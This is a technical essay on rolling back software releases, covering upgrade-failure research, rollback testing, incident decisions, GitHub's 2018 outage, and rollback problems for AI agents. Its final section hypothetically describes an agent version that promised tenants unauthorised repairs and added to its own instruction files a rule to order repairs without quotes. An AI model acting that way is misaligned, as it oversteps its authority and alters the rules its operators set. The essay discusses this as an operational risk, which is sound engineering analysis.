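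The stop has to leave enough time for a restore. If the team has announced a four-hour closure and measured that a restore takes an hour and a half, it has two and a half hours to finish the conversion and all the checks and decide whether to continue. The orders table wouldn't fit, because its backfill alone takes 5.6 hours. Restoring the backup after the service reopens would delete any new orders, so it's worth having a few staff test the new version before reopening.

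## Testing the way back before it is needed

A team can find many rollback faults in a test environment by installing the new version, letting it write data and then returning to the old version. Most of the evidence on what such a test should look for comes from research on upgrades. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) examined 123 upgrade failures in eight open-source systems, including the databases Cassandra and HBase and the distributed file system HDFS. They randomly sampled resolved bugs that mentioned upgrades from the projects' issue trackers, excluding faults that would also occur in a fresh installation of the new version. Reviewers later reproduced the results, according to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*.

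### What breaks in an upgrade

In 77 of the 123 cases (63%), the two versions made incompatible assumptions about data that one wrote and the other read. About 60% of these incompatibilities were in persisted data and the rest in network messages. Most of the other failures came from the upgrade procedure itself. In one, the upgrade took longer than the 30 seconds a client program allowed for a server to restart, so the client permanently stopped using that server.

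Upgrade failures tend to be serious. Of the 123, 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% of all failures in an earlier study of similar systems. Where the reports gave version details, 63% of the failures were missed in testing and found only after the new version was released. The study probably includes too few failures that were fixed by a rollback because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, operators who solve a problem by going back to the old version may never report it.

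The 77 incompatibilities divide into 50 of syntax, where the reading version couldn't parse the data, and 27 of meaning, where it parsed the data but handled it wrongly:

| Kind | Where the fault lay | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A format the developers had designed themselves | 41 |
| Syntax | A format defined with a standard library such as Protocol Buffers | 7 |
| Syntax | A list of enumerated values | 2 |
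| Meaning | Incomplete checking or handling of versions | 16 |
| Meaning | Wrong use of a standard library | 6 |
| Meaning | Other | 5 |

In 24 of the 41 cases with a home-made format, the developers had written code to handle the difference, but the code had a bug. A design review would have approved many of these changes, so a team also has to run the code on real data.

One of the failures, MESOS-3834, was in Mesos, a system that shares a cluster's machines among programs. Each worker machine saves a checkpoint, a record of its state that it can resume from after a restart. Version 0.22 didn't put an ID in the checkpoint, but version 0.24 assumed that every checkpoint had one. After the upgrade, every worker crashed when it read its checkpoint. A new installation of 0.24 would have worked, because all its checkpoints would have had IDs.

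HDFS-1936 shows that a version stamp can be wrong. HDFS saves its directory of files in an image marked with a layout number. The developers raised release 0.20's number from 19 to 31. Later releases treated any image numbered above 24 as compressed, but release 0.20 didn't compress its images, so a later release tried to decompress plain data and failed. The developers proposed linking each number to a list of the features that the release supports, instead of assuming that a higher number includes every earlier feature.

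### Why these faults are cheap to find

Upgrading between two consecutive major or minor versions is enough to trigger more than 80% of the failures. None needs more than three machines to reproduce, and 57% need only one. Close to 90% are deterministic, so they happen every time with the right versions and data, regardless of timing. Half of them appear if a team runs the system's standard stress test (large numbers of common operations) with default settings during an upgrade. About 70% have obvious symptoms, such as a crash.

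The upgrade failures reached users because most test suites run one version at a time. Four of the eight systems had some upgrade tests, but these used only a few hand-written workloads. In Cassandra, one of the four, nearly 80% of upgrade failures still turned up after release. Kafka's upgrade test had accidentally skipped the versions that contained one of the faults. A test report should therefore list which versions were tested as well as whether the test passed.

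Zhang and colleagues built two tools to find such faults. One of them, DUPTester, simulates a three-machine cluster on one computer, runs a system's existing tests on the old version, then starts the new version on the files those tests leave behind. It also tests gradual upgrades and new machines joining an old cluster. It found 20 previously unknown failures in Cassandra, HBase, Kafka and Hive, 14 of which crashed the upgraded machine. But it reproduced only five of the 15 known failures it was tried on, because the existing tests didn't contain the operations or data needed for the rest, so passing such a test is weak evidence that an upgrade is safe.

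DUPChecker compares the format definitions in two versions without running either. It found 878 incompatibilities in seven systems, mostly in formats defined with Protocol Buffers or a similar library called Thrift. The developers of HBase and Impala confirmed all the reports about their systems. But DUPChecker checks for only two kinds of incompatibility, which made up nine of the 77 in the study, so it is useful as a quick first check but can't replace running the programs.

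DUPChecker warns when the new version no longer requires a field that the old version does. This warning is more important for a rollback than for an upgrade, because the old version may reject new records that lack the field. A team that wants to be able to roll back should treat it as an error.

### Finding the rare cases

Some faults need an unusual combination of data that nobody thought of including in a test. Fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, can find such combinations, but upgrades make it slow. Han, P C and colleagues (2026), in *UpFuzz*, measured 145 seconds for a minimal HDFS upgrade, so one test cluster could try fewer than 600 a day. Their tool, UpFuzz, tries to spend those upgrades on the data most likely to cause trouble:

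1. It works backwards from the code that writes to disk to find out which data in memory ends up there, directly or through copies.
2. It compares the definitions of those data structures in the two versions and notes which have changed.
3. It runs generated commands on the old version. Just before the data is saved, it looks for properties it hasn't seen before, such as an empty list, two equal values or a rare combination of properties in one table.
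4. It generates more tests like the ones that produced unusual data close to a changed definition. It always upgrades after a test that produced something new, and skips the upgrade for some of the others.
5. After an upgrade, it looks for crashes and errors, and checks that the new version gives the same answers as the old one.

A known Cassandra fault shows why the third step is needed. A user had dropped the last column of a table, and one row ended exactly at the edge of an index block, a unit Cassandra uses for searching. After an upgrade from 2.2 to 3.0, a query for that row returned two rows. Most fuzzers favour inputs that make a program run new parts of its code, but neither the dropped column nor the row's position does that. A conventional version of UpFuzz didn't find the fault within 24 hours, while the full version found it in about 13 hours on average.

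UpFuzz found 15 previously unknown format bugs in Cassandra, HBase and HDFS, eight of which developers have confirmed. Six of the 15 crash the cluster and four lose or corrupt data. Seven appeared only when the analysis of stored data was switched on. UpFuzz couldn't consistently trigger two of those seven within 24 hours, and the shortest recorded time to trigger one of them was 120 hours, so a clean day-long run can still miss bugs. Adapting UpFuzz to another system takes a graduate student about two weeks, which is little work for a database that thousands of companies use, but probably too much for a small internal service.

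The introduction to the UpFuzz paper attributes almost two thirds of upgrade failures to inconsistent data formats. Chameleon, the research cloud that supplied some of the machines, repeats the figure in its summary, *UpFuzz*. This overstates the earlier finding, because the two thirds are the 77 cases of incompatible interaction, which include network messages and differences of meaning. Persisted data accounts for about 46 of the 123 failures, or just over a third.

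### What upgrade studies can tell us about rollbacks

Both research projects concentrate on upgrades, where new code reads data that old code wrote. After a rollback, old code has to read data that new code wrote. Rollback faults are probably also easy to reproduce, since they too need only two versions and some saved data. It is less certain how common they are, but they could well be more common than upgrade faults, because forward compatibility is harder to arrange than backward compatibility.

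Some of the upgrade failures could also happen in a rollback. During a gradual upgrade of Cassandra, old servers received a new kind of ID from upgraded ones, couldn't parse it and stopped working. A gradual rollback would have produced the same mixture of old and upgraded servers.

DUPTester also found a fault that prevents rollback after a failed start. Cassandra 4.0 won't start if it finds tables in a certain old storage format, but before it stops, it writes log entries that crash version 3.11.4 when it reads them. The operator then can't start either version. When the Internet Computer's new software failed at startup in 2024, the previous version could take over, but the Cassandra fault shows that a team can't count on that. Teams should test a rollback from a failed start as well as from a successful one.

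HDFS has a longer record of failed downgrades. Han and colleagues tried UpFuzz on known faults, including an HDFS fault that occurs on any downgrade between the affected versions, whatever the data. Apache's *Downgrade Failed from 3.2.0 to 2.7 because of incompatible stringtable* traces it to a commit that changed how HDFS saves a table of text strings and was described as a fix for possible corruption. One operator, fengwu (2020), could go back from 3.2.1 to 2.8.2, but not to 2.7 or 2.7.2. Another, yuyanlei, tried going from 3.3.4 to 2.7.2 with about 69 million blocks of data, and the old version crashed on startup. After yuyanlei added the corruption fix to the old version, it crashed again with a different error, because directories had lost their owners and groups. The first fault had hidden the second, so a team has to repeat the whole test after each repair.

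Even code meant to make a rollback possible can introduce a fault. Apache's *Introduce a minimum compatible layout version to allow downgrade* describes how HDFS keeps the old layout number and leaves new features off until the administrator finalises an upgrade, so that the old version can still read everything. But Apache's *NN restart fails after RollingUpgrade from 2.x to 3.x* reports that version 3 put the old number on its log while writing the entries in the new format. Nothing went wrong until someone restarted the upgraded server, which then read the log as if it were in the old format and failed to start. Apache's *HDFS-15566* records the same kind of mistake in upgrades to version 3.3.0, and a test would miss both faults unless it restarted the new version.

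### Amazon's test, step by step

AWS tests rollbacks directly, in what it calls upgrade-downgrade testing. It sets up a test environment that resembles production and sends it simulated traffic throughout, for example by creating records and reading them back in quick succession. The test has three stages:

1. Install the new version on about half the servers, so that old and new code run side by side.
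2. Install it on the rest.
3. Roll back in the same steps until every server is running the old version.

Each stage lasts long enough for every service operation, background process and batch job to run at least once. A team can start a monthly job by hand instead of waiting for it. The release passes if no errors or unexpected behaviour occur at any stage.

Two changes at AWS passed their tests but caused errors in production. In both cases, the old and new versions had never run at the same time in the test environment. One environment had only a single server for each service. The other had several, but the team updated them all at once to save time. AWS now runs several servers behind each test service, in different data centres, and uses the same deployment settings in testing as in production.

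Other failures in this field suggest some additions to Amazon's procedure. A service with four test servers might use this sequence:

| Step | Servers on the new version | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Load realistic data and record the answers to a fixed set of queries |
| 2 | 2 | Have each version read and edit what the other has just saved |
| 3 | 4 | Run every job, use every new feature, and restart each server |
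| 4 | 2 | Repeat step 2 |
| 5 | 0 | Restart each server, run every job and repeat the queries |
| 6 | 4 | Upgrade again and look for missing or outdated values |

The test needs the recorded answers because a misread number doesn't cause an error. The test program should also keep its own list of the correct values for everything it saves and compare it with what each version returns. A wrong value, such as a price in cents read as euros, should fail the test even if every request succeeded.

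Step 6 catches damage that the old version does silently, such as deleting a customer's opt-out from phone calls because it doesn't recognise the field. Kubernetes' *Production readiness* asks developers whether they have tested this sequence of upgrading, downgrading and upgrading again. It accepts a description of manual tests because the project lacks the tools to require automated ones.

The result of a rollback test can also depend on how the new version stops. The database MariaDB 10.2 won't start on files that version 10.3 has modified, even after 10.3 has shut down normally. A developer proposed letting it start if 10.3's log was empty, but not after a crash, because 10.2 can't process some of the entries that a crash leaves in the log. A team is especially likely to need a rollback after a crash, so it should run the test once after a normal shutdown and once after killing the new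 version in the middle of its work.

If the service depends on a database that is also being upgraded, the team must check that the database supports downgrades. Kubernetes, for example, keeps its data in the database etcd. *Empowering etcd reliability* (Zhang, 2024) describes three stages of work on downgrades for etcd 3.6, the last of which was still unfinished at the time.

Some operators leave time for this test after the upgrade. Oxide, which makes server computers, planned to upgrade its CockroachDB database over two of its own releases. The first would install the new database version but keep the option to downgrade, and Oxide would then test the downgrade in a long-running test environment. The second would make the upgrade final. Fan and Zhou describe a similar two-step upgrade in *Introducing two-step control plane minor upgrades with rollback safety*. Google offers it to Kubernetes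 customers from version 1.33, giving them a period to check the new version while they can still roll back.

### What small or new data sets miss

A freshly generated test database contains only what the current version writes. Production may hold rows from ten earlier versions, tables with dropped columns and settings that nobody has used for years. The Mesos workers crashed because of files from an older version, and Cassandra 4.0 failed on a storage format it no longer supported. Neither fault can appear in a test that starts the new version on an empty disk.

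The amount of data matters too. If one record in *N* triggers a fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* records includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*n*

If the old version fails on one record in 50,000, a test with 1,000 records has only a 2% chance of including such a record, while a test with 150,000 has a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, a test needs about 3*N* records to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that affects one record in *N*. This assumes that the sample comes from production. If a script generates the records and never produces the kind that fails, a larger sample won't help.

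Some faults depend on the total amount of data and not on any single record. After an HDFS upgrade, each storage server deleted its discarded files in one go. Servers with many such files were too busy to send their regular signals, so the controlling server marked them as dead. One user lost hundreds of servers this way. A small test also understates how long a rollback takes. If the old version has to rebuild an index on startup and handles 5,000 files a second, it needs two seconds for a test set of 10,000 files and more than two hours for 40 million.

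The best test data is a full copy of production restored from a backup, which also tests the backup. Where privacy rules forbid this, the team can replace names and addresses with invented ones, but it should keep the original lengths, empty fields and unusual characters, because these often break programs. The team can also keep sample files from every past release, which takes less work. HDFS developers do this to check that new versions can open old files. To test a rollback, the team should also edit those files with the new version and then open them with the old one.

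### When to repeat the test

A passed rollback test applies only to the two versions tested. RBS had tested going back from Version 2 of its scheduler, but the version it put into service had an extra patch. Even small patches matter, since six of the upgrade failures that Zhang and colleagues studied occurred between two bug-fix releases of the same minor version. A simple rule is to repeat the test whenever either build changes, including when someone patches the old version. Configuration changes should count too, since Stripe's rollback failed because of newer settings.

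The deployment tool can apply the rule by storing the exact identifiers of both builds and their configuration with each test result. It would then mark a rollback as tested only if all of them match what is running now and what the team wants to go back to.

The team only needs to test a new release against the versions it might go back to. Testing every pair would take much more work, since ten releases make 45 pairs and an eleventh adds ten more. For most services, it's enough to test against the previous version and the oldest version the team still lists as safe. The test against the oldest version is needed even if every neighbouring pair has passed, as fengwu's results for HDFS 2.8.2 and 2.7.2 suggest.

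An urgent patch may not leave time for a test that lasts several hours. In that case, the team can spend a few minutes checking whether the old version can read a set of files and records saved by the patched build. They can then release the patch to a small share of servers while the full test runs. The quick check has to come first because even those few servers may write to a shared database.

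## Choosing in an incident between rolling back, fixing forward and restoring

When a release fails in service, the engineer on duty has four options. She can roll back the code alone, roll back the code and convert the data that the old version can't read, release a roll-forward fix, or restore an earlier copy of the data and replay the writes made since. The choice depends mainly on what data the new version has written and how long each option would take.

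In an invented example, version 1 of a booking service for clinics stores each appointment as a separate record. Version 2 adds repeating appointments, each stored as a single record containing a rule such as "Tuesdays at 10:00 for six weeks". Version 1 can't read these records, so it skips them and shows the slots as free. Version 2 also has a bug that makes it confirm both bookings when two patients choose the same slot at almost the same moment. Clinics start to complain 40 minutes after the release.

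### What to do before choosing

The engineer should first stop the writes that are doing harm. Turning off repeating appointments with a feature flag would stop Version 2 from saving records that Version 1 can't read, but the double bookings would continue. Read-only mode would stop both, but patients could only view their appointments. In 2012, Knight Capital removed its new code without first stopping the flagged orders that were still arriving. A team needs to practise using read-only mode because, according to O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations*, measures like this won't work if nobody uses them.

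She should also block other releases and copy the current data before anyone tries to repair it. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020), a study of 30 incidents, describes an engineer who accidentally deleted about 300 GB, some of it permanently, while trying to speed up a database copy.

Next, she finds out what Version 2 has written. If the records carry a format version, one query is enough:

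```sql
SELECT format_version, count(*)
FROM appointments
WHERE updated_at >= '2026-10-06 09:00'
GROUP BY format_version;
```

The service has made 3,000 writes a minute, or 120,000 in total. If each write changed a different record, the query finds 115,200 records in the old format and 4,800 in the new one. It doesn't find deleted records, queued messages or cache entries, which she has to check separately. A similar query finds about 200 slots, each of which Version 2 has given to two patients.

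She then compares these results with what Version 1 can read. The review before the release should have established this. If it didn't, she can start Version 1 on a copy of the data and open some records of each kind. In this case, Version 1 can't read the 4,800 repeating appointments. At six visits each, it would offer 28,800 booked slots to other patients.

### The four options after 40 minutes

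Suppose installing any version on all the servers takes 10 minutes. The team has a tested script that turns each repeating appointment into six ordinary ones. At 20 records a second, the whole conversion takes four minutes. Copying the records beforehand takes one minute, and checking the result takes five. A fix takes 80 minutes: 30 to find the bug, 20 to write the correction, 20 to test it and 10 to install it. Restoring the database takes an hour, replaying 120,000 writes at 100 a second takes 20 minutes, and the final checks take another 20.

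| Option | Minutes without bookings | Records lost | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back the code alone | 10 | None erased, but 4,800 unreadable | Version 1 gives away up to 28,800 slots |
| Roll back and convert | 20 | None | A mistake in the script affects 4,800 records |
| Roll-forward fix | 80 | None | The hurried fix fails or adds another bug |
| Restore and replay | 100 | 4,800, unless the team converts those requests first | Patients receive messages twice or lose confirmed slots |

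Rolling back with a conversion is the best choice. It takes ten minutes longer than rolling back the code alone, but 4,800 patients keep their appointments. The team should keep the original records, because the converted ones no longer show which visits belong together. Restoring without the replay would be the worst choice, because it would lose all 120,000 writes to remove 200 double bookings.

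Neither a rollback nor a fix repairs those double bookings. Staff still have to phone one patient from each pair.

The fix takes 80 minutes if the first attempt works. If one hurried fix in four fails and each new attempt takes another 80 minutes, the average is about 107 minutes. But if nobody has prepared the conversion script for rolling back, writing and testing it could easily take an hour, and rolling back would then take as long as the fix.

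### After 10 minutes and after two days

If Version 2 has been in service for *t* minutes, rolling back with a conversion takes 16 + *t*/10 minutes, and restoring and replaying takes 80 + *t*/2 minutes. The other two times don't depend on *t*.

| | After 10 minutes | After 40 minutes | After two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes since the release | 30,000 | 120,000 | 8,640,000 |
| Records Version 1 can't read | 1,200 | 4,800 | 345,600 |
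| Roll back the code alone | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Roll back and convert | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Roll-forward fix | 80 minutes | 80 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Restore and replay | 85 minutes | 100 minutes | About 25 hours |

After 10 minutes, the team could roll back even without a conversion script. A short script would mark 7,200 slots as taken, and staff could then enter the 1,200 repeating appointments by hand. At two minutes each, that is 40 hours of work, or two hours for 20 people. After 40 minutes, the work would take 160 hours.

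After two days, the roll-forward fix is the best choice. It becomes faster than rolling back with a conversion after 640 minutes, or just under 11 hours. After two days, the data has also had effects outside the database, because the service has sent reminders and patients have attended appointments that a restore would delete. A fault that nobody noticed for that long may also be mild enough to leave Version 2 running. The team could search for double bookings every few minutes, phone the affected patients, and spend a normal working day on the fix.

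These times are invented, but a team can measure its own and work out beforehand when a fix becomes faster than a rollback.

### The case for rolling back first

When a team at Google reasonably suspects that its new release is at fault, Hilton writes, it rolls the release back first and investigates afterwards. The team doesn't have to justify the rollback, as long as it records the problem it saw. His main argument against fixing forward is that a developer whose manager is waiting beside the desk is likely to make mistakes in coding, testing or deployment. Google has often seen hurried fixes fail or make matters worse. Even a fix that works leaves the service running a version that hasn't been through the usual tests. Visser adds that users keep seeing errors while developers look for the cause.

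AWS advises teams to roll back automatically, even before they know whether the new release is to blame. Surfing Complexity's *dear researchers* (2026) explains that responding to an incident has a different aim from debugging. Responders want a healthy service as soon as possible, so they undo recent changes on much weaker evidence than a developer would need to identify a bug. In one incident that Sillito and Kutomi studied, engineers noticed that a memory leak had begun around the time of a configuration change. They didn't undo the change because they couldn't see how it could have caused the leak, and they spent hours on other explanations. The change was the cause, and they later wished they had rolled it back.

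Weak evidence is enough to justify a rollback if a mistaken one would waste ten minutes, but not if it would hide 4,800 appointments. The argument for rolling back also depends on the old version being known to work, which may be true only with the old data and settings.

The choice also depends on how long a fix takes to deploy. In 2021, GitLab's *FY22 Q1 Delivery OKR*, a statement of the company's quarterly goals, put the normal time at about six hours, including tests and a canary release. Engineers could install an urgent patch faster by bypassing the pipeline, but GitLab considered this a significant risk and wanted rollbacks to replace such patches. Rolling back first makes sense when the normal process takes hours and the faster one is risky.

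### The case for fixing forward

The engineer John Vincent wrote in a 2011 post on deployment myths that "it's typically more risky to rollback than rolling forward". Bird (2011) quotes this advice in *Rolling Forward and Other Deployment Myths* and calls it irresponsible. He worked on systems that handled thousands of transactions a second and were connected to hundreds of other companies. He accepted that rollbacks are hard to prepare, but a team without one can only fix forward.

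Bob Walker of Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, gives a fuller defence of fixing forward in *Pitfalls with SQL rollbacks and automated database deployments*. He recommends it unless something catastrophic happens. On a loan system he worked on, the team could correct a known fault, verify the change and install it in all four environments in under 30 minutes. To roll back, a team would have to go through the changes line by line, work out which data the rollback would alter or delete, and test the result on a copy of the database. Walker thinks this takes at least two hours and has seen it take days.

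Walker's comparison is slightly uneven because his 30 minutes begins once the team knows the cause, while his two hours includes all the analysis for the rollback. A team that reviewed and tested the rollback before the release would already have done most of that analysis. But Walker is right that rolling back gets harder once people start using a new version. Teller gives the example of billing, where invoices soon spread to spreadsheets, emails and payment companies, any of which may later refer to an invoice number that the old version doesn't recognise.

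The two sides are partly discussing different things. Hilton wants to return to old code that already works with the current schema, and recommends a preparatory release to ensure that it does. Walker mostly warns against reversing changes to the database itself, and also recommends preparing compatible database changes in advance. Both would probably roll back the code if the release was only minutes old and had saved no new data.

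Rolling back first is right if the old version can read everything in the store, still works with the current settings and can be back in service quickly. The team doesn't need to know the cause to do this. Fixing forward is right if the team knows the cause, the correction is small, and its normal tests and deployment take minutes. It is also right when the old version can't work with the new data and no conversion is ready. Frequent small releases make both options easier, because there are fewer changes to search for a bug and fewer to lose in a rollback.

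AWS's *Migration Rollback Strategies* offers a compromise based on the severity of the fault. It recommends an immediate rollback for a critical, system-wide fault with no quick solution. If a critical fault affects only one part and should take less than two hours to repair, the team should try a fix first. It should always fix minor faults rather than roll back. The team also sets a time limit in advance, and rolls back if it can't explain the problem and how to solve it by then. This stops engineers from trying "just one more fix" for hours. But the guide's table has no column for what the new version has written, so an engineer who followed it in the clinic example could give away 28,800 slots. She should apply the time limit only to options the data allows.

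### What engineers have done in practice

Microsoft's incident records show how often teams use each remedy. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh et al., 2022) studied 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams, and Satarin's 2023 slides of the same name give the figures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) used similar categories for incidents in Microsoft's AI services between 2020 and 2024.

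| What ended the incident | Microsoft Teams | Microsoft's generative AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% | 15.2% |
| Code fix | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Configuration fix | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| Change to infrastructure, such as more servers | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Improvised measures | 11.8% | 22.4% |
| Recovered without a repair | 7.9% | 19.7% |
| Repair by another company or team, or by a customer | 15.8% | 10.0% |

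Rollbacks were two to three times as common as code fixes. In Teams, code bugs caused 27% of the incidents, so engineers must have ended most of those incidents without correcting the code. Correcting code or configuration by hand also took significantly longer than rolling back. These figures don't prove that rolling back is better, because engineers probably rolled back in the easier cases, where a recent change was the obvious suspect and the old version still worked.

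The shares also understate how common rollbacks are after a bad release, because many of the incidents weren't caused by a release. Code bugs, configuration bugs and deployment errors caused 52.7% of the Teams incidents. If every rollback was for one of these incidents, engineers rolled back in a little over 40% of them.

Sillito and Kutomi, by contrast, found that fixing forward was slightly more common than rolling back among incidents that began with a deployment. There were only ten such incidents, too few to tell us much about the industry as a whole, but the interviews help explain the choice. Engineers avoided rollbacks that would remove a lot of other work or wouldn't repair the stored data.

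One engineer stopped a rollback partway through because the old version seemed to have the same fault as the new one. The new version had saved bad entries in a cache, and the old version reported errors when it read them. The engineer wasn't confident enough to ignore the errors and continue. An engineer in this position should check whether the errors come only from entries that the new version saved. If they do, clearing those entries and finishing the rollback should stop the errors.

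### GitHub's choice in October 2018

GitHub faced the same choice between restoring service quickly and keeping recent data, although it had not released any software. At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, maintenance work cut the connection to its main data centre on the US East Coast for 43 seconds. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes the 24 hours that followed.

During those seconds, the software that manages GitHub's databases made the West Coast copies the primary ones, which receive all new writes. When the connection came back, GitHub's programs began writing to the West Coast. But the East Coast databases held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West, so each site now had data that the other lacked. If GitHub had gone back to the East Coast, it would have dropped everything users had saved in the West since the switch. It couldn't copy that data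 to the East either, because of the unmatched writes there.

By the time engineers understood the problem, the West Coast databases had taken writes for nearly 40 minutes. GitHub decided to keep those writes, knowing this would make the site unusable for many people, because most of its programs still ran on the East Coast and couldn't handle the delay of sending each database request across the country. Engineers also paused webhooks, the messages GitHub sends to other companies' software when something changes on the site, and stopped publishing users' web pages.

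To return safely, GitHub restored the East Coast databases from backups and then applied the newer changes from the West. Preparing and loading several terabytes of backups took hours. The East Coast had working primary databases again by 11:12 the next morning, but dozens of other copies were still hours behind, so users saw inconsistent data. At 06:51, GitHub had predicted recovery in two hours, but it took more than nine, partly because the copies fell further behind as people in Europe and the US started work.

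GitHub then had to process more than five million delayed webhook events. The system dropped about 200,000 of them because they had passed a time limit, which engineers extended once they noticed the problem. The incident ended after 24 hours and 11 minutes, but GitHub still had to reconcile the few seconds of unmatched East Coast writes, including 954 in one of the busiest databases. It planned to merge what it could automatically and contact users about the rest.

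Returning to the East Coast at once might have taken an hour or two, so the decision probably led to most of a day of poor service. It was still reasonable, because GitHub stores other people's work and they might never have been able to recreate a lost half hour of it. A service whose users could easily repeat their last half hour might choose differently. GitHub tested its backups every day but had never had to rebuild a whole database cluster from them.

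### Rewind, repair and replay

GitHub's newer writes were correct, so it could copy them unchanged. After a faulty release, the newer writes may be wrong, and copying them would then bring back the damage. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a fuller restore that reruns users' requests instead of copying the results.

Their method has three steps. The operator rewinds the whole system, including the operating system and the program, to a copy made before the damage, then repairs it in any way she likes, for example by removing a faulty upgrade. Finally, the system replays every user request made since the copy through the repaired program.

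Brown and Patterson built this for an email server. A separate program between the users and the server recorded each request as an intention, such as "delete this message". The messages needed permanent identifiers, because the server's message numbers change whenever someone adds or removes a message. The program could keep days or weeks of requests on one disk and slowed the server only a little. The parts specific to email took about two months of one person's work.

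The main difficulty is that people have already seen the original results and acted on them. If a user deleted a message after reading it and the replay changes its text, the system cancels the deletion and tells her, because she might not have deleted the new version. If a replayed request needs a folder that no longer exists, the system creates a substitute under "Lost & Found". For other differences, it leaves a message in the mailbox to explain and apologise.

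A request that failed the first time may succeed when replayed after the repair, but the user may no longer want it to. If a user couldn't create a folder and then chose another name, replaying her first attempt would leave her with two folders. The system therefore doesn't replay requests whose failure it has reported to the user. When incoming mail can't be delivered, the system tells the sender at once that delivery has failed but will be retried, and it sends the final rejection about four hours later, which gives the operator time to repair the server.

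In the clinic example, replaying the requests on a corrected version would reject the second patient in each double booking. That is the right result, but about 200 people already have a confirmation, so the clinic would have to contact them, as it would after a rollback. The replay would also have to avoid resending the other patients' confirmations.

Restoring one system can also cause trouble because the other systems it works with are not rewound. Walker's loan system used a separate program to decide on each application. After his team restored the loan system in a test, a user resubmitted a loan that had already been approved. The decision program still had a record of the first request, so it treated the second as fraud and rejected the loan. A replay would need to recognise repeated requests and reuse the original decision.

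Rewind, repair and replay therefore suits a service with a small set of well-defined requests and few connections to the outside. Email fits well because people are used to messages arriving late or out of order. The prototype treated the server as a single unit. Brown and Patterson expected to extend it easily to a service that keeps each user's data on one machine, but thought that data shared between machines might need more advanced methods. A team can't add the method during an incident, because the requests must already have been recorded.

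### When automatic rollback should ask a person

Automatic rollback is useful while the old version can still read everything in the data store. It can respond to an alarm within seconds, even at night. But a deployment tool usually records only which version it installed last. When a stage fails, Amazon's CodePipeline, for example, returns to the most recent version that completed that stage and reports that the rollback succeeded, whether or not that version can read the new data.

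In the clinic example, a canary with 5% of the traffic would save six repeating appointments a minute, so automatic rollback would become unsafe after about ten seconds. The team can avoid this by keeping the feature flag off during the canary release and turning it on later as a separate step. Once the flag is on, the tool should respond to an alarm by turning it off, and should get the approval of the engineer on duty before replacing any code.

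The tool should also ask in these situations:

- The team has removed a column or other data that the old version uses.
- The configuration has changed since the old version last ran.
- The old version would start with an empty cache, and the database might not cope with the extra load.
- The tool has already rolled back once and the alarm is still active, which suggests another cause.

Teams should turn off automatic rollback for releases they have classed as one-way, so that nobody can approve a rollback by mistake during an incident.

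Other automatic responses need similar limits. In GitHub's outage, the database software was working as configured when it moved the primary databases to the other coast. GitHub wrote in its analysis that it planned to change the configuration to prevent such moves between regions. Sillito and Kutomi describe a partial outage in which healthy servers began to fail their automatic health checks. The load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers, then removed all the servers, making the outage complete.

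If the tool asks an engineer who needs ten minutes to wake up and log in, the clinics' service makes another 30,000 writes in the meantime. The tool can switch the service to read-only mode while it waits, if the alarm is serious enough to justify turning patients away. Its message should include the number of records in each format and the oldest safe version, so the engineer doesn't have to look them up before deciding.

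## What AI agents write that outlives a rollback

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, using tools for tasks such as searching files, querying a database or sending an email. An agent version is the combination of model, instructions, tools and memory format that the agent runs with. Replacing any of these makes a new version, even if the code stays the same.

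Suppose a property company uses an agent to handle tenants' repair requests. On Monday, Version 2 goes into service with a newer model. By Friday, it has promised several tenants repairs that the company doesn't pay for, so the company goes back to Version 1. By then, Version 2 has spent five days writing to the company's systems:

| What Version 2 wrote | What the rollback changes | What it leaves |
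|---|---|---|
| Memory notes about tenants and landlords | Version 1 writes any new notes | Version 2's notes, which Version 1 reads and acts on |
| Edits to instruction files | Nothing, unless the company stores these files with the program | The edited instructions, which Version 1 now follows |
| Working files, such as scripts and half-finished plans | Version 1 takes over the unfinished work | The files, including plans Version 1 might not have made |
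| Business records, such as repair orders | Version 1 handles new orders | The orders already placed |
| A search index of embeddings (numerical codes for text) | Version 1 codes its search terms with its own embedding model | Entries coded with Version 2's model |
| Saved sessions | Version 1 answers the tenant's next message | The earlier conversation, with its promises |
| Scheduled tasks | Version 1 carries them out when they fall due | The instructions and times that Version 2 chose |

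Instruction files need particular care because they are part of the agent version. If Version 2 added the rule "order urgent repairs without asking for a quote", Version 1 will follow it after the rollback. The company is then running the old model with new instructions, a combination nobody has tested, while thinking it has gone back to a version it knows. Stripe's rollback in 2019 failed for a similar reason, when old code ran with newer settings.

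Agent software often stores conversation state and long-term notes separately. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves each conversation's state through a "checkpointer" and keeps facts shared across conversations in a separate "store", according to its maker, LangChain. Clearing the saved conversation state after a rollback therefore doesn't delete the long-term notes.

### Saved sessions and workflow histories

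Some of this data causes the same format failures that occur in other software. When a user returns to a saved conversation, LangGraph loads the state and matches it to the fields that the current code defines. According to LangChain's *Managing State Schema Changes Across LangSmith Deployment Versions*, LangGraph treats a renamed field as one field removed and another added, which orphans the old data. If a field's data type has changed, loading the state may cause an error.

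Suppose Version 2 renamed the field `msgs` to `messages`. After the rollback, Version 1 looks for `msgs` in a conversation that began under Version 2 and finds nothing. Depending on the code, it fails or asks the tenant to describe the leak again. A conversation may also have paused at a step that exists only in Version 2. LangGraph finds the next step by its name, so Version 1 presumably couldn't resume it.

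A developer describes having this problem after an upgrade in *How does persistence layer handle changes to state over time?*, a thread on LangChain's forum. Their agent had stored one item's colour and size in separate fields, and a new version replaced them with a list of items. New conversations worked, but in old ones the agent's tools couldn't find the item. The developer was nervous about converting the saved conversations because LangGraph spreads them over several database tables in a form that is hard to edit. A rollback would cause the reverse problem, because the old tools would look for a colour field in conversations that have only a list.

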